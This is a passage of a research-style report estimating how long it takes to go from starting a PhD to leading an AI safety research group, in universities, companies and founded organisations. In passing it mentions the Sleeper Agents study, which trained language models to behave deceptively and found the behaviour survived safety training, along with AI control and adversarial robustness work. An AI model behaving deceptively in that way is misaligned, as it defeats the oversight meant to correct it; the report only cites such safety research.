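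Main and Wang (2019), in *Is Postdoctoral Training Linked to Faculty Careers and Higher Salaries*, come closer to answering the question because they include people who never became professors. They linked two American surveys to follow engineering PhDs up to 2013, left out people who had gone straight to the tenure track, and matched postdocs with similar people who had taken other jobs. Seven to nine years after the PhD, postdocs were about 10 percentage points more likely to be in a tenure-track post than the people they were matched with. They were 12 points more likely than people who had started in industry, but 6 points less likely than people who had started in other non-tenure-track academic posts, such as research or teaching faculty.

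Main and Wang treat these results as descriptive. The surveys don't record publications or whether a person wanted to become a professor, and people who take jobs in industry often don't want to. Wanting an academic career could therefore explain much of the 12 points. The comparison with other academic posts handles this problem better, and it shows no advantage for the postdoc. But universities may have given the research and teaching posts to stronger candidates.

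In the same study, the median salary within three years of the PhD was $71,025 for former postdocs and $92,755 for the others. Former postdocs who went into industry took about nine years to catch up, while among tenure-track professors the two groups' salaries did not differ significantly. The initial pay gap is probably larger for computer scientists today. According to the National Academies, median starting salaries in 2023 were $170,000 in industry and $110,000 for nine months' work in academia, and postdocs usually earn less than professors.

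Each year of a postdoc also means one less year of running a group, but only for someone who could have got a faculty post straight away. The loss is smaller if she already chooses her own questions and supervises students as a postdoc.

Candidates skip the postdoc when they already have a good offer, when they need the money, or when a company will let them do the research they want. In AI safety, some also skip it because they expect advanced AI soon and would rather spend the next two years on research than on improving a CV. That reasoning is sound if the job they take instead offers about as much freedom as a postdoc, but weaker if it is a contributor job with little time to develop a research agenda.

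### How long successful candidates wait

The most direct figures on the wait in computer science cover only professors of Chinese descent. Wang (2024), in *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions*, studied how tensions between China and the United States had affected these professors. He identified 1,078 of them in tenured or tenure-track posts at 108 leading American universities, and looked up when each received a doctorate and began an American faculty career. Among those who started as assistant professors in 2024, the average gap was 1.30 years in computer systems and 2.27 years in interdisciplinary fields, which include robotics and human–computer interaction. The averages for artificial intelligence and theory fell between the two.

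This average of 1.3 years is much shorter than the 4.9 years Flaherty found for astronomers. It also seems consistent with the Taulbee figures, in which some new professors come straight from a PhD and many others from a postdoc. But individual waits could vary widely. For example, the average would be 1.3 years if 57% of people started in the year of their PhD and 43% waited three years.

The figures may not apply to everyone. Wang only looked at professors in post in the summer of 2024, so the averages exclude people who were still waiting or had given up, which is the selection problem discussed earlier. Many people starting in 2024 were also missing because university websites didn't list them yet. Less prestigious universities may hire people earlier or later in their careers than these 108 do. And because Wang recorded only years, someone who graduated in December and started the following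 August counts as having waited one year rather than eight months.

Descent probably matters less than immigration status. At least 81% of the professors had a bachelor's degree from outside the United States, and many would have needed a visa when they graduated. Among engineers, Main and Wang found that temporary residents were 10 percentage points more likely than citizens to take postdocs, perhaps because fewer other employers could hire them. If the same is true in computer science, the average time from PhD to first faculty post for all new professors could be somewhat shorter.

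Wang also reports that the gap grew in all four fields over two decades. However, his data omit professors who started in 2004 but left before 2024, and they may have waited a longer or shorter time to be hired. He also warns that data collected from the web by one person will contain mistakes. The range of 1.3 to 2.3 years is therefore a reasonable estimate only for people who succeed at leading departments.

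### Academic leads in AI safety

Two recent appointments, one at a North American university and one at a European institute, illustrate the move from a PhD to a first faculty post in AI safety. Liu, a computer scientist not known for safety research, is included for comparison.

| Person | PhD | In between | First post with own group | Years from PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhijing Jin | 2024, Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and ETH Zürich | Research post at the same Max Planck Institute | Assistant professor, University of Toronto, announced for July 2025 | About 1 |
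| Maksym Andriushchenko | 2024, EPFL | Postdoc at EPFL | Group leader, ELLIS Institute Tübingen, September 2025 | About 1 |
| Chong Liu (comparison) | 2023, UC Santa Barbara | Postdoc at the University of Chicago | Assistant professor, University at Albany, apparently 2024 | About 1 |

Jin, who works on language models, including the safety of systems in which several AI models interact, is a clear example of a deferred start. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Zhijing Jin will become Assistant Professor at the University of Toronto* (2024) announced her appointment on 15 July 2024, with a start in 2025. The University of Toronto's *New faculty spotlight* later gave the month as July. It is less certain whether she started then. *Zhijing Jin*, a page from CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that awarded her a chair in 2025, calls her an assistant professor, but an undated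 Max Planck Institute page, also titled *Zhijing Jin*, still calls her "incoming".

Jin was probably leading research before she became a professor. *Zhijing Jin*, from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, lists her in the funder's AI Safety Science programme and describes her as a postdoc and future professor. She had written more than 65 papers by then. She may well have chosen research questions and directed other people's work before arriving in Toronto, though a list of papers can't establish this.

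Andriushchenko took the European route of leading a group at a research institute. He received his PhD in 2024 and stayed at EPFL as a postdoc, according to Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*. In September 2025 he joined the institute, a German centre for AI research, to build a group on AI safety and alignment. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems also lists him as a research group leader.

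ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026) announced a $1,000,000 grant for his safety research four months after he started his post. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had already supported his PhD. He had also worked on safety with OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute before taking up the post. A new PhD without such contacts could wait longer for both a post and a grant.

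These two cases are not a representative sample, because both people succeeded and both had unusually strong records. Andriushchenko won a prize for the best thesis in his department, and Jin had a professorship lined up by the summer of the year she graduated. Their cases show that a person can go from a PhD to an academic AI safety group in about a year, in Europe as well as in North America. It is not known how many of their classmates tried to do the same and are still postdocs or have left.

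## From a faculty post to a working research group

A new assistant professor formally leads a research group before it has any members. In an American computer science department, the first doctoral students typically arrive about a year after the professor starts. Someone who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 and takes the average time to get a faculty post would have a group in 2035 or 2036. Its first students would receive their doctorates in 2041 or 2042.

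### The first years in the post

American universities generally admit doctoral students once a year. Most applications arrive around December, departments make offers in winter and spring, and the students start in autumn. A professor who starts in August 2034 can first choose students that winter, and they arrive in autumn 2035.

The one-year delay is an estimate from this calendar, since there seem to be no published figures on how soon new computing professors get their first doctoral student. Some get one sooner. Someone who signs a contract and defers the start date, as Liu did, may be able to recruit during that year. New professors can also take on a student in the department who wants a different advisor, or hire a postdoc at any time of year.

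Professors have other duties while they supervise students. *The Assistant Prof Job* (Chidambaram, 2023), the first chapter of a handbook for aspiring computer science professors, compares the job to founding and running a company. At a research university, the professor teaches at least one course a semester, applies for grants, reviews papers and sits on committees. The Computing Research Association's *CRA Taulbee Survey Definition Guide* puts teaching at 20–40% of a tenure-track professor's time and service at 10–20%, which leaves 40–70% for research. Chidambaram joined the University of Texas at Austin in autumn 2016. According to the university's *New Faculty Profile Vijay Chidambaram*, he had soon helped design a new course and commented on the design of two or three others.

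Start-up money for new professors varies in what it covers without further approval. Under NC State's *Faculty Startup Support* (2025), departments in the college of humanities and social sciences pay for ordinary needs such as computers, software and assistants, but they can ask the college to help pay for a laboratory or a major research programme. Computing departments have different budgets, but an AI safety researcher who wants to train large models may well need similar extra support. Someone who works on theory or small models can start with very little. Larger experiments need specialised processors or rented computing time, and buying and setting up the hardware can take months.

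Start-up money runs out, so the professor also has to win grants. The Computing Research Association's *Graduate Support* reports that in 2025 external funds paid for about 60% of research assistants in American computing departments, while universities paid for 99% of teaching assistants. A professor without a grant can therefore often keep a student, but the student spends part of the week teaching.

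Chidambaram writes that the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large public funder of American research, accepts about 26% of proposals. If a new professor had that chance with each proposal and the decisions were independent, submitting three would give a 59% chance of at least one grant (1 − 0.74³). According to UT Austin, Chidambaram received an NSF CAREER award, a grant for early-career faculty, in 2018, about two years after he started. Philanthropic money can come sooner. Andriushchenko had a philanthropic grant within four months.

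### When the students' work begins to show

New doctoral students take courses and learn methods before they produce much. Even a quick project takes several months, and peer review adds more, so a professor's first paper with a new student may well appear two years or more after the appointment.

Author lists give some indirect evidence on the pace, because the student who did most of the work usually comes first and the supervising professor last. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,453 professors at North American departments, excluding journals and conferences that list authors alphabetically. For the 2,036 professors with careers longer than six years, it compared the first three years after hiring with the next three. In the second period, 70.1% were first author on a smaller share of their papers.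 On average, the balance between first and last authorship kept shifting until about the eighth year.

The shift began earlier at prestigious departments, perhaps because professors there start working with students sooner or have larger groups. A professor's most productive year was most often the fifth, when students recruited in the first year would be in about their fourth year. Many tenure decisions also come shortly after that, so the students may not be the main reason for the peak.

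These figures suggest that professors take several years to go from doing the work to directing it, but they don't show when anyone first led a project. For example, a professor who had largely stopped being first author before being hired would show no shift. The data also cover only people who still held their posts in 2011, some of whom had started in the 1970s, and AI researchers now publish faster.

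A new group can be a good place to do a PhD. In *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, which covers 250,838 advisor-student pairs, students of early-career advisors published more than those of late-career advisors and were more likely to have an American faculty post within five years. In mathematics and computing, the odds of a post differed by about 16%, and the difference was no longer significant after controlling for the students' publications. Closer supervision could explain the additional publications, though students who choose early-career advisors may also differ from other students. Late-career advisors had an advantage in contacts, as their students in mathematics and computing were more likely to go on working with the advisor's collaborators independently of the advisor.

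### What the tenure decision changes

According to Chidambaram, the tenure decision comes after six years at UT Austin but after ten at Carnegie Mellon. A professor with tenure can lose the job only in extraordinary circumstances, such as fraud. A professor who is denied tenure normally has to leave, and any students who haven't finished may need a new advisor.

Most professors have led a group for years before they get tenure, but tenure may affect which questions they choose. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* follows 12,611 American professors from five years before tenure to five years after. Their publication rates rose steeply until the year before tenure, then stayed high in lab-based fields and fell in some others, including mathematics. About two-thirds of the professors took up at least one new topic within five years of getting tenure, and nearly all of them also continued an old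 one. The papers professors published after tenure combined earlier research in more unusual ways, but a smaller share were among the most cited 5% in their subfield and year.

People from similar PhD programmes who went to Europe or to American government laboratories showed no such break in their publication rates. The study can't establish that tenure caused the changes, because everyone in the main sample got tenure and the move towards unusual work was gradual. But the changes are what one would expect from people who need a strong publication record by a fixed date. An assistant professor whose most important safety question is unlikely to produce papers soon has a reason to put it off, or at least to work on something more publishable alongside it.

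### The calendar for a PhD that starts in 2027

The median American computing doctorate takes 5.7 years, so a student who starts in autumn 2027 would finish around the middle of 2033. Candidates hired by leading departments then wait an average of 1.3 to 2.3 years for their first faculty post, which puts it in autumn 2034 or 2035. The first students arrive a year later and take another 5.7 years to graduate.

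The table repeats the sum for a European doctorate of three to four years and for an American student who graduates in mid-2027.

| Milestone | US PhD, starts autumn 2027 | European PhD, starts autumn 2027 | US PhD, finishes mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own doctorate | 2033 | 2030–2031 | 2027 |
| First faculty post | 2034–2035 | 2032–2034 | 2028–2029 |
| First doctoral students arrive | 2035–2036 | 2033–2035 | 2029–2030 |
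| First students graduate | 2041–2042 | 2036–2039 | 2035–2036 |
| Years until first students arrive | 8.0–9.0 | 5.3–7.3 | 2.3–3.3 |
| Years until first students graduate | 13.7–14.7 | 8.3–11.3 | 8.0–9.0 |

The PhD is the longest stage, taking up about two-thirds of the eight or nine years before someone who starts in the United States has a group. The professor's PhD and the first student's together account for about four-fifths of the roughly fourteen years before the group produces its first PhD graduate. Halving the wait for a faculty post would save only about a year.

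The European dates hold only if the professor and the students all finish within the nominal three to four years, which many candidates don't. The dates are also based on American figures for the wait after the PhD and for the arrival of students, for lack of better ones. Most Europeans also do a master's first. Someone who starts a two-year master's in autumn 2027 would have their first doctoral students between 2035 and 2037, hardly sooner than the American who starts a PhD that autumn.

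A student who graduates in 2027 has already finished the longest stage. If she is hired in the 2026–27 round, she could start in autumn 2027 and take on her first students in autumn 2028. If they take the average time, they would graduate in 2035 or 2036, about when someone who starts a PhD in 2027 would take on a first student.

These totals are rough because they add a median (5.7 years), averages (1.3 to 2.3 years) and an estimate (one year). Adding the medians of two stages doesn't generally give the median of their total. Suppose each of two independent stages takes one year for 60% of people and five years for the other 40%. The median for each stage is one year, but only 36% of people finish both in two years, and the median total is six. PhD lengths vary less than this, so the error here is probably much smaller. The figures also describe different groups, since the 5.7 years cover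 all computing graduates and the hiring gap covers only the minority who become professors at leading departments.

A professor who starts in 2034 or 2035 would face a tenure decision six years later, in 2040 or 2041, probably before their first student graduates. Students then graduate slowly. In 2025, the median programme awarded about 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor, or roughly one every two years, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*.

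### Fewer new students, more new doctors

In the 2025 Taulbee Survey, CRA reported that the number of new doctoral students in computer science fell by 15.0% in a year, while the number of doctorates rose by 16.1%. The doctorates were awarded in the 2024–25 academic year, mostly to people who had started around 2020, while the new students arrived in 2025–26.

*Doctoral Programs* gives the counts behind these percentages for 63 departments and schools that had reported every year since 2020. They awarded 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, up from 1,164 in 2024 and 897 in 2020. They took in 1,446 new students, down from a peak of 1,714 in 2021 but still 17.8% more than in 2020.

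Lost or delayed funding is a more likely cause of the fall in 2025 than a lack of applicants. Between 2022 and 2025, applications to these departments rose by 88% from international students and by 44% from domestic ones. Miller and Smith write in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that cancelled and delayed federal grants have made universities reluctant to commit to supporting a student for five or six years. Some now let departments admit students only if the money is already there. Both work for the Association of American Universities, which has an interest in more federal research funding, but their explanation fits the rise in applications.

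In their own data, which cover all subjects, 55 universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025. Demand had also weakened by then. International applications fell by 21%, though domestic ones rose by 3%.

The fall in admissions immediately affects professors who want to recruit. A new professor may have plenty of good applicants but permission to admit only one. Start-up money reserved for students offers some protection, unless the university restricts admissions for everyone.

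The supply of future faculty changes much later. At the median pace, the students who started in 2025 will graduate around 2031, and most of those who become professors will start in 2032 or 2033. CRA expects fewer doctorates in the early 2030s, followed by fewer candidates for postdocs and faculty posts. A student who starts in 2027 might face less competition for these posts, but only if departments keep hiring. The shortage of money that reduced admissions could also reduce faculty posts.

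The 16.1% rise in doctorates is already affecting the job market, but less than one might expect. Among the 63 departments' new American PhDs whose jobs were known, the share going into academia fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025. If these shares apply to all computer science doctorates, about 4% fewer people entered academia in 2025 than in 2024, despite the record number of degrees. This is a rough calculation, since the shares also include graduates in computer engineering and information science.

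CRA suggests that the number of doctorates may be at or near its peak. It could still rise for another year or two, because the large class that entered in 2021 will reach the median time to degree in 2027. Departments that reported awards for 2025 averaged 20.2 computing doctorates, and those that gave forecasts for the following year expected an average of 23.3, though the two sets of departments aren't the same. Students who graduate in 2027 may therefore compete with an unusually large class.

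## Leading a team in a company, institute or non-profit

In a company, institute or non-profit, a researcher becomes a lead when a manager lets them choose a project and colleagues join it, or when the employer forms a team around their work. These employers have no yearly hiring season for research leads and no tenure clock. The move can happen soon after the PhD, but its date is less often public than that of a faculty appointment. Among the few PhD holders whose careers are documented well enough, reaching a recognisable lead post took about two to seven years, though founders can skip this wait.

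### From research scientist to team lead

A new PhD usually enters as a research scientist. According to *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a 2022 advice document, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) expected research scientists to propose and lead projects. It didn't expect this of research engineers, but they could do so if they persuaded a manager and some collaborators. OpenAI and Anthropic called both groups "member of technical staff", so the title doesn't show who leads. For example, MATS's *Ethan Perez* lists Perez as a member of technical staff at Anthropic, where he leads a team.

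A researcher needs little formal authority to lead a first project. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (Shah and Irving, May 2022) advertised jobs for research scientists, research engineers and software engineers. On the alignment team, a researcher could start a project by convincing their manager that it would reduce the risk from AI about as much as anything else they could do, and by finding enough colleagues who wanted to work on it. Every project also needed an explanation of how it would reduce that risk. A researcher who meets these conditions and directs the colleagues who join is leading research, usually without a new title.

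Researchers can also practise leading by supervising people who aren't permanent staff. Perez and other senior company researchers mentor fellows through MATS, and companies take interns. A fellow or intern stays only for months, so the employer risks little by letting a fairly new researcher supervise one. The researcher has to find a question worth answering that is small enough to finish in that time, which is a good part of a lead's job.

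The clearest example of moving from a project to a team is Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, who has no doctorate. He was first author of *Sleeper Agents*, which trained language models to behave deceptively and found that the behaviour survived standard safety training. In January 2024, following the paper, he announced that he was leading a new team, with two other members, to look for ways Anthropic's own alignment methods could fail. He was still leading it that October, and linked its work to an internal review that the company's safety policy had begun to require (Hubinger, 2024, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*). By September 2026, his title was Alignment Science Lead, according to Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn’t the Only One* (2026).

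The research that justified Hubinger's team had already appeared when he got his title in January 2024, so dating his leadership from the title would put it too late. It is also hard to tell from outside who led the research. MATS credits Perez with having led work on sleeper agents too, and he and Hubinger may both have done so, since a large project can have more than one lead.

### What employers look for

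In its 2022 advertisement, DeepMind asked for more research experience and a longer publication record from research scientists than from engineers. It didn't ask engineers for a PhD. Research scientists could apply without one if they had comparable research skill, although the teams didn't expect to see such candidates in practice. The advice document, also from 2022, describes the PhD as an explicit requirement for DeepMind's research scientists. The advertisement is better evidence for the formal rule on these two teams, but both sources suggest that nearly everyone hired as a research scientist had a PhD.

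The rule was looser once people had the job. A DeepMind research engineer had been last author on a recent paper, a position that often goes to the supervisor. An engineer without a PhD could therefore lead research, but had to earn the chance after being hired, while a research scientist had it from the start.

Employers' needs have changed since then. In an interview that Wiblin recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025, Rohin Shah said that his safety and alignment teams at Google DeepMind had plenty of ideas but, over the previous year or two, had come to need more people who would take an obvious approach and get it working in the company's models. That made software engineering more important relative to finding the best possible method and writing a paper about it. He added that research judgement still mattered because somebody has to test whether the approach works.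 MATS Research heard similar accounts in its interviews from the same months.

The first job after a PhD is a less reliable step towards leading a team than the title "research scientist" suggests, because a graduate may get into a company quickly and then spend years on work that gives little practice in choosing questions. But someone who has repeatedly got safety methods into a product knows which ideas the company can use, and a manager has reason to give them more responsibility. There is no published evidence on which effect is stronger.

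Senior leadership roles also involve work that a PhD teaches little of. Logan Graham heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests whether the company's most advanced models could endanger national security. In a CV published by the US Congress, Graham (2025) lists research projects on cybersecurity, biosecurity and models' ability to act on their own. The same entry also lists building a team of 15 researchers, managing dozens of outside contractors, and briefing allied governments and the press.

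### What a team lead can decide

A professor with funding can usually choose any question that a grant will cover. In a company, management often sets the agenda and the lead chooses among projects that serve it. Non-profits don't necessarily give leads more freedom, because many started with one agenda and hire people to carry it out. DeepMind's alignment team in 2022 gave its members more freedom than most teams, and deliberately brought together people who disagreed about what to work on.

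Safety leads also lack the final say over what the company releases. Shah described his role as advisory. If he thinks a model shouldn't launch, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, who can take the recommendation higher, but the chief executive can overrule them both. Shah doesn't consider this a flaw, because he thinks a safety lead should give decision makers the right information and that demanding a veto treats the company as an opponent.

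Even when everyone agrees with a lead, they may have to wait to get a safety change into the company's model. A company releases one main model at a time, and that model has to follow instructions, respond quickly, handle many languages and meet perhaps a hundred other requirements. A change that makes it safer can make it worse at something unrelated. According to Shah, Google DeepMind can therefore make only a few safety changes at once. Filters that work outside the model are easier to change.

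In return, company leads have resources that few professors can match. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who quit a German doctoral programme in AI safety, points out that academics have little computing power and can't examine the internals of the most advanced models. The essayist told a reader that this was a medium-sized problem. Academics can study small models, build benchmarks or test a company's released models for weaknesses, but the essayist had regularly dropped ideas because the experiments needed too much computing power.

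Company leads don't have to teach or apply for outside grants, and they can start with experienced colleagues. Hubinger's team had three members when he announced it, while a new professor typically waits a year for a first doctoral student. But the professor then keeps that student for five or six years and sees them become an independent researcher, whereas a company can move a lead's staff to a more urgent project at any time.

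A lead's position may also be short-lived. In *24*, an episode of his podcast on AI risk research, Filan (2023) discussed OpenAI's Superalignment team with its co-lead, Jan Leike, who was working to a four-year deadline. According to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*, he became co-leader in June 2023 and joined Anthropic in May 2024, so he held the post for about eleven months. An assistant professor normally has six years before the tenure decision. However, MATS's *Jan Leike* lists him as co-lead of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Company leads can often move to a competitor, which partly makes up for the lack of tenure.

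Companies also have reasons to keep some results secret, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or methods that competitors could copy. A lead may therefore do important work that never appears under their name. They may still be free to speak publicly. In September 2026 Hubinger, a senior employee at Anthropic, wrote publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Other companies may not accept such statements from their senior employees.

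### Four dated careers

The table below lists each person's first lead post in AI safety that has a public date or can be dated roughly. They may have led a project before that.

| Person | PhD | In between | First documented lead post | Years from PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | UC Berkeley, 2020 | Research scientist, DeepMind | Recruiting for DeepMind's alignment teams, May 2022; head of AGI safety and alignment by December 2025 | About 1.5 to 2 if recruiting meant leading, otherwise at most 5 |
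| Logan Graham | Oxford, 2020 | Adviser to the British prime minister | Head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, from November 2022 according to his CV | 2 to 3 |
| Ethan Perez | New York University, by 2022 | Research scientist, Anthropic | Leading Anthropic's adversarial robustness team, probably by 2024 | Perhaps 2 |
| Jan Leike | Australian National University, about 2016 | Six-month postdoc, then DeepMind and OpenAI | Co-lead of Superalignment at OpenAI, June 2023 | At most about 7 |

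Shah began his PhD in 2014 with research on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*, he became convinced that AI safety was important and in his fourth year joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a safety research group at Berkeley. He also wrote the weekly *Alignment Newsletter* on new work in the field. He moved to DeepMind as a research scientist as soon as he finished, or very soon after, and already held the post when CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021) appeared on 1 January.

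Less than a year and a half later, he was recruiting for DeepMind's alignment teams with Geoffrey Irving. This strongly suggests that he was already leading people, though a senior contributor who didn't lead a team could also have written a job advertisement. By December 2025 he was the company's head of AGI safety and alignment (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). He therefore started leading a team between zero and five years after his PhD, most likely less than two.

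The advertisement came less than two years after Shah finished his PhD, between four and five years after he moved into safety in 2017, and nearly eight years after he started the doctorate. The second figure is close to the published estimate of around five years for learning to lead. One career can't confirm the estimate, though, and Shah had three years of research training in another subject before he switched. His newsletter may also have helped, because it gave him a reason to judge other people's research every week.

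Graham spent very little time as a junior safety researcher. He started a doctorate in engineering science at Oxford in 2015 and worked on machine learning, causality and interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs. In April 2019, before finishing it, he joined X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects, as the first hire on a project on machine learning and biology. He wrote the first 5,000 lines of code, then hired and led three machine learning researchers. For part of that year he was also a research scientist at Babylon Health, a British health company, where he led a project that produced two papers.

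He received his doctorate in 2020. From July 2020 to July 2022 he was a special adviser to the British prime minister, responsible for AI, research funding and technology security. According to his CV, he conceived and wrote the UK's national AI strategy. He started working at Anthropic four months after leaving government.

Graham's time to leadership depends on the definition, because he led machine learning researchers on a biology project about a year before his doctorate but first headed a safety team two to three years after it. He left Oxford for government and spent most of the time between the doctorate and the safety post outside research, so the gap doesn't show how long he needed to learn to lead research. His years in government may well have helped him get the job, which involves testing for national security risks and briefing officials. The date he became lead is also a little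 uncertain, because he lists a single title for his whole time at Anthropic, and people often do this even when they were promoted after joining.

According to Filan, Leike worked at DeepMind for four years before joining OpenAI in early 2021, so he must have started at DeepMind around the beginning of 2017. He had spent the previous six months as a postdoc at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, so he finished his PhD around the middle of 2016, seven years before June 2023.

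That figure is almost certainly too high, because he was probably a research lead well before OpenAI announced Superalignment. At DeepMind he built early versions of systems that learn from human feedback, and MATS also credits him with developing OpenAI's approach to alignment research.

The order of events in Perez's career is clearer than the dates. *Ethan Perez*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, places his PhD before his move to Anthropic in 2022. It also describes him as leading the adversarial robustness team, which studies how people can get round a model's safeguards. The profile presumably dates from 2024, since it mentions *Sleeper Agents* as recent work. MATS credits him with leading several projects, including work on debate between AI systems, which had interested him since before his doctorate. If he led some of this research as a student, there was no gap between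 his PhD and leading research.

These four people became well known, and three of them now work at Anthropic. Their careers show that a company can give someone a lead role within two or three years of a PhD, but not how many of the research scientists who joined at the same time are still contributors rather than leads.

### Founding an organisation

A founder can lead a team without being promoted, but needs funding. The amount can be small at first. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had two research staff, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, and hoped to hire one or two more. ARC did theoretical research, so it presumably spent most of its money on salaries. A group that wants to train or test large models needs a computing budget and good engineers from the start. Both kinds of group need someone to handle payroll, visas and accounts, unless a larger organisation hosts them.

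Reputation matters too. The 2022 advice document names Christiano and Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, as examples of people who had learned to set good new agendas. Funders could judge Christiano by years of earlier work, but a new PhD has only a thesis, some papers and a few people who will vouch for them. A funder who doesn't know the subject will find it hard to tell whether a new PhD's agenda is promising or just confidently presented.

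Some experienced researchers have complained that the funding system makes independent leadership much harder than the shortage of leads would suggest. Large funders invite proposals on a few favoured subjects. Smaller funds are more flexible, but one could take three months or more to decide and then paid for only a year. A founder on those terms has to apply again by the ninth month to avoid a gap in funding, and can't promise a new employee a second year. Others replied that grantmakers had too little time to study unfamiliar work, so an agenda they could understand quickly had a large advantage. Conditions may have improved since then.

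The interval for a founder can be zero or negative because people can start an organisation before finishing a PhD. Someone who founds an institute in March and receives the degree in September has an interval of minus six months. A small negative interval may mean very little, since the thesis could have been finished in February and then waited for examiners. However, a founder who starts two years before receiving the degree has led research as a student.

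Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave each co-founded a safety organisation in 2022, the same year they received their doctorates from Berkeley. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, and Gleave co-founded FAR.AI.

Founding an organisation reveals less about a person's ability to lead research than any other milestone. A faculty committee questions candidates about their five-year plans, and a company has usually seen someone's work before giving them a team. A founder has the title from the first day and may still have most of the job to learn. Founders also spend much of their early time on fundraising and administration, so they have less time for research than a postdoc. Organisations that close after a year soon disappear from the lists researchers use to study founders.

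As an intern at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, Perez considered postponing his PhD to start a robotics company with a friend. After a last-minute call with a careers adviser, he decided that he needed more research experience and a doctorate. He later became a lead, but the robotics company wasn't a safety organisation, so his case is weak evidence on whether a safety founder should wait.

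### Leads without a doctorate

People who recommend a PhD often point out that most research leads in industry have one. The 2022 advice document makes this claim and suggests that a PhD teaches research skills that are hard to learn any other way. The opposing essay counters that the leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. These are presumably Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind and Olah at Anthropic, though the essay doesn't name them.

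These claims don't conflict. Two people are enough to prove that a doctorate isn't necessary, even for running a prominent team at a leading company, but two cases don't show what is usual. The advice document's author could name ten exceptions in April 2022, people without PhDs who were doing the work of a research lead and clearly deserved funding. If there were no others, most leads had PhDs as long as the field had more than twenty leads. It may well have had more, with an estimated 300 full-time technical staff that year, but nobody seems to have counted the leads.

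The claim that most leads have PhDs also rests on fewer observers than the number of guides suggests, because the guides partly repeat one another. The advice document adapts its account of leads and contributors from Shah's career advice, and its author acknowledges copying text from Shah, Gleave, Nanda and others. None of the guides gives a count of leads at any company.

Buck Shlegeris, who has no doctorate, heads Redwood Research, a non-profit known for its work on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their developers. Shah named this work in 2025 when asked which outside research had been most useful to Google DeepMind. Someone without a PhD can evidently lead a team and set a research agenda that a large company takes up.

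Of these four, only Hubinger's time from entering the field to leading a team can be estimated with some confidence from public work. In *39*, a later episode of the same podcast, Filan (2024) introduces him as a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, where he worked on theoretical alignment. If he entered the field with *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper from that period, he took about four and a half years to get his own team. He had already led substantial research by then, so he led his first project sooner than that.

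That is about as long as Shah took from entering safety research to recruiting for DeepMind's teams. Counted from the PhD, Shah looks more than twice as fast. A comparison between people with and without doctorates should therefore never count from the degree for one group and from entry into the field for the other. The fairest common starting point is probably the end of the bachelor's degree, because the count then includes the years spent on the PhD.

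The two camps disagree less about the alternatives to a PhD than the title of the opposing essay suggests. The essay recommends starting as an engineer and moving gradually into research, among other routes. The 2022 document accepts this route but warns that an engineer has less time for research than a doctoral student. The essay concedes that a PhD is a good place to develop judgement about ideas, and that the degree may help people rise in some organisations. On either view, someone with an offer from a team with an excellent mentor can reasonably skip the PhD. The two camps disagree mainly about people whose best offer is an ordinary engineering job or an ordinary advisor.

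### Training, selection or a growing field

Suppose a careful count found that 70% of company safety leads had doctorates. Their training could explain this, but so could hiring rules. If a company hires almost only people with PhDs for posts where they are expected to lead, most of its leads will have PhDs even if the degree taught them nothing.

Selection by universities adds to this. According to the 2022 document, an applicant to one of the top 20 machine learning programmes needed, very roughly, a first-author workshop paper and about third authorship on a major conference paper. A student who had done this before starting would probably have had a better than average chance of becoming a lead anyway.

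To separate training from selection, a study could follow people who were all offered a place on a doctoral programme with a good safety advisor, and compare those who accepted with those who took a research job. It would measure time from the date of the offer for both groups. Experienced researchers would rate each person's research proposals at the start and after five years, without knowing who had done a PhD. The ratings would show whether the doctoral students had improved more, and career records would show whether employers had promoted them sooner. People may decline the offer because they have something better, so the comparison wouldn't be perfect, but it would provide far stronger evidence than a list of leads and their degrees.

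Growth in the field also creates lead posts, regardless of how anyone was trained. Suppose each lead directs five contributors and 5% of leads leave each year. If the field stays the same size, with 100 leads and 500 contributors, five lead posts open each year, so a contributor's average chance of promotion is 5/500 = 1%. If the field grows by 26% a year, the rate that takes it from 300 people to 600 in three years, it needs 26 additional leads as well as five replacements, and the chance rises to 31/500 = 6.2%.

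The ratio of five to one and the departure rate are invented, but the effect of growth doesn't depend much on them. Even with growth, promotion is slow for the average contributor. At 6.2% a year, it would take about eleven years for half of a group of contributors to become leads, even if none of them left. Someone who gets there in two years has either done unusually well or joined a team growing much faster than the field.

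Companies can also hire leaders from outside, as Google DeepMind did when it recruited Dragan, a Berkeley professor, as its head of safety. Such hires fill posts that contributors might have had, while new organisations create more of these posts. A study would therefore need to compare people who entered in the same year and record how fast their employers grew. Someone choosing between two jobs can ask how many people each team expects to add and how many of its current leads joined as contributors.

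## How to weigh the wait against forecasts of advanced AI

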